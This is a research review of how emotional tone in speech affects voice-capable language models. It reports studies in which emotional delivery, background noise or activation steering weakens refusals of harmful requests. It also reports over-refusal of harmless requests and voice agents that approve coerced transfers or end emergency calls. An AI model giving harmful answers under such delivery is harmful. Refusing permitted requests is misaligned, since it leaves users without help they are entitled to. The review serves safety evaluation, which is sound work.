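A model can't respond to what a tone conveys unless it registers the tone. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, point out that safety studies of emotional delivery didn't check whether models registered it. They gave eight models 353 harmless tasks, such as mathematics problems, in neutral and frustrated voices. Seven of the models recognised strong acted anger in at least 73% of recordings. But when the wording was neutral, each model labelled the milder frustrated voice as frustrated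 in at most 3.1% of recordings. Human listeners judged excerpts from these recordings correctly 65% of the time.

The frustrated voice clearly changed the accuracy of only one model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which improved by 7.7 percentage points. But that model labelled the voice as frustrated in only 1.7% of recordings, so a change in behaviour after a change in tone is not evidence that the model interpreted the tone.

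The models that recognise emotion best are not the ones with the least stable refusals. Qian and Li found that a panicked tone had a large effect on Qwen2-Audio, but that model was much worse at naming the speaking style than Qwen2.5-Omni, whose refusals are more stable. Even Qwen2.5-Omni judges emotion poorly when the words give no clue. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that it identified the emotion in 34% of such recordings, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

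Ultravox may be an exception. In *StyleBreak*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models and found that emotional tone weakened Ultravox's refusals the most. They suggest this is because Ultravox does better on emotion tasks, but they didn't test this.

### Does the effect follow the emotion's meaning?

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* does not show that fear weakens refusals more than disgust does, even though fear gives a model a more obvious reason to help. Of the five emotions, disgust had the highest rate of harmful answers in three of the ten models (tied with happiness in one of them). Fear had the highest rate only in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Even in that model, intense fear drew harmful answers to 3 of 520 requests, compared with 7 for moderate fear and 6 for mild fear.

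Anger is even harder to explain this way. An angry person who asks how to hurt someone sounds more dangerous, so a model that understood the tone should refuse more readily, but MiniCPM-o refused less readily. In Qian and Li's test, panic also defeated nearly all the refusals that anger did, although the two emotions suggest very different intentions.

An authoritative voice had no visible effect in a control test by Yu and colleagues, who used explicit harmful requests without a surrounding story. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 6% of the requests whether the voice was plain or authoritative.

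*AOR-Bench* allows a similar check with harmless requests. In its 500 recordings, the speech sounds harmful but the background sound makes it harmless, for instance by revealing an emergency response. The researchers then varied the speaker's emotion, sex and speed. Emotion lowered Qwen3-Omni's refusal rate and slightly raised Gemini 2.5's, and a happy voice had a larger effect than a fearful one in both models. The description of the recordings lists angry speech where the results list fearful speech, so the label may be wrong. The researchers found no consistent pattern across models and suggest that current models may be poor at hearing such fine detail.

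*AOR-Bench* uses background sounds to test more directly whether models use sound to interpret a request. All 12 models refused some of these harmless requests, with Gemini 2.5 refusing up to 66%. When the researchers added a written description of the background, every model refused less often. The models evidently made more use of the information in writing than as sound.

Commercial voice agents also tend to act on a caller's words rather than tone of voice. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four of them, including GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Acting as emergency dispatchers, all four ended the call when a crying caller insisted that nothing was wrong. Acting as bank officers, they approved a transfer requested in a frightened voice in 19 of 20 calls. Three of the four could identify the distress or fear when asked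 directly.

The best evidence that a model can treat alarm as a reason to act comes from *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026), which tested 28 voice systems on calls where the right action depended on the sound. The four leading systems followed the words alone in 6% of cases involving acute alarm, such as panic, gasping or grief, compared with 52% of cases involving quieter states, such as confusion or resignation. These systems' actions therefore depend on what the emotion means.

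But the leading systems usually needed to be told that emotion mattered. They did clearly better than a system that reads only a transcript when their instructions included a rule about the caller's state, but had no detectable advantage on emotional calls without one. Tests of harmful requests don't normally include a rule that tells the model to help a panicked speaker, so the models would have had to work one out for themselves, which these results make less likely.

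### Does emotional wording have the same effect?

If a model responds to distress itself, expressing distress in words should also weaken its refusals. In Qian and Li's control, emotional wording in a flat voice had much less effect than neutral wording in a panicked one. Li and colleagues found that rewriting requests in emotional language was more effective overall than speaking them in an emotional tone, except in Ultravox. Emotional tone raised the rate of harmful answers by about 9 percentage points on average. They note that rewriting a request can also hide its intent, so the comparison is uneven.

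*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by adding a statement of distress to typed requests and leaving the rest unchanged. The table shows how two text models responded.

| Model | Harmless requests without a useful answer: plain | With distress | Harmful requests answered: plain | With distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 22.9% | 0% | 0.5% |

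Distressed wording made both models less helpful, sometimes because they offered reassurance instead of an answer. If a distressed voice had the same effect, models should refuse more requests spoken that way. In *AOR-Bench*, however, Qwen3-Omni refused slightly fewer harmless requests when they were spoken in a fearful voice. The two tests used different requests, but they give little support to the idea that emotional speech and emotional wording have the same effect.

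Emotion could also weaken refusals without giving the model a reason to help. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a direction in text models' activations that tracks arousal, meaning how calm or agitated an emotion is. Steering the models towards high arousal cut refusals on a set of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Steering them towards calm made them refuse harmless requests far more often. Sun and colleagues propose that typical refusal words, such as "sorry", differ in arousal from compliant words, such as "sure". Steering would then change which words the model is likely to write, regardless of what it has inferred about the speaker.

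An agitated voice might shift activations the same way, but Sun and colleagues didn't test speech. Arousal also doesn't easily explain why a whisper defeated so many refusals in Qian and Li's test. Miao and colleagues found that agitated wording made two of the same text models refuse harmless requests more often. Emotional input evidently doesn't always have the same effect as a strong artificial shift in activations.

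### Do the request and meaningless sounds matter?

Qian and Li's results don't establish that the model treats distress in a speaker's voice as a sign of crisis, although self-harm requests had the highest rate of harmful answers among their six categories. That rate counts any request that got a harmful answer in at least one of six deliveries, including fast and commanding speech, so it doesn't isolate the effect of distress. The high rate could also be due to chance. If all the requests were equally vulnerable, a random group of the same size would have a rate at least as high about 7% of the time, and self-harm stands out only because it ranked highest of the six. A model responding to a crisis should also offer support, but the judges found these answers harmful.

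In Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, background noise raised the larger SALMONN's rate of harmful answers by more than 20 points. Noise doesn't usually convey urgency or authority, so the meaning of a speaker's tone can't explain that increase. In the same benchmark, noise didn't weaken Qwen2-Audio's refusals, which seems more consistent with a model responding to what a tone means, but screaming didn't weaken them either. Some noises carry meaning, such as a siren that might suggest an emergency, so a steady hum would be a better control.

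A speaker's age and sex don't change the words of a request either, though they might reasonably affect the answer. In Li and colleagues' test, models gave harmful answers to elderly voices more often than to children's, by 13 percentage points on average, and to male voices more often than to female ones, by 8 points. Extra caution with a child makes sense, but there is no similar reason to treat men and women differently. Li and colleagues note that the models were more vulnerable to lower-pitched voices. In *AOR-Bench*, however, Qwen3-Omni and MiMo-V2-Omni refused male voices more often than female ones, which doesn't fit a simple rule about pitch.

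A more direct test would separate what a tone conveys from how it sounds. Researchers could play a harmful request in a calm voice and add a written note that the speaker sounds panicked. If the note weakened refusals as much as a panicked recording did, the tone's meaning would be enough to explain the effect. If the note had no effect, the sound itself would be a more likely cause. Mangla used similar notes in ordinary service and emergency calls, where they made systems more likely to act on emotion, but didn't test harmful requests.

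### Why the explanation affects the remedy

If unfamiliar sound disrupts refusals, developers could train a model to respond the same way to every voice. That might also work if the model treats tone as part of the request, but the model would lose cues it needs in other conversations. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) describes a hotline caller who talks about being forced to move out of a school dormitory. The words alone could seem neutral, so the researchers add a note to the transcript that the caller is trembling and sobbing. In one of Mangla's scenarios, a caller gasps while mentioning a tight chest. All four leading systems detected the gasping, and none simply booked the appointment that the words suggested.

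*VoxSafeBench* found that voice models' safeguards often weakened when the right response depended on the speaker's voice or the surroundings, usually even though the models could detect those cues. Training a model to ignore tone could make this worse.

Developers could instead let tone affect how a model responds without letting it make the model reveal harmful information. *ParaBridge* (2026) trains a speech model to use cues in the voice and background. In one example, this made the model more cautious, as it detected a child in the background and replaced adult content with something suitable for a family. The original model responded only to the words.

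Instructions can also help, especially if they are specific. Mangla took emotional calls that the instructions had no rule for, then added a rule and a description of the caller's voice. Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of correct actions rose from 40% to 83%. Bartelds and colleagues tried a more general instruction not to act on the words alone when the voice signalled distress or coercion. The four systems then escalated the frightened caller's bank transfer in 15 of 20 calls, but they still ended the call in 19 of 20 cases when the caller was crying.

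To check a remedy, developers would need to test the model on both harmful requests and genuine calls for help, spoken in the same distressed voices. If they tested only harmful requests, a model that had stopped responding to distress altogether would pass.
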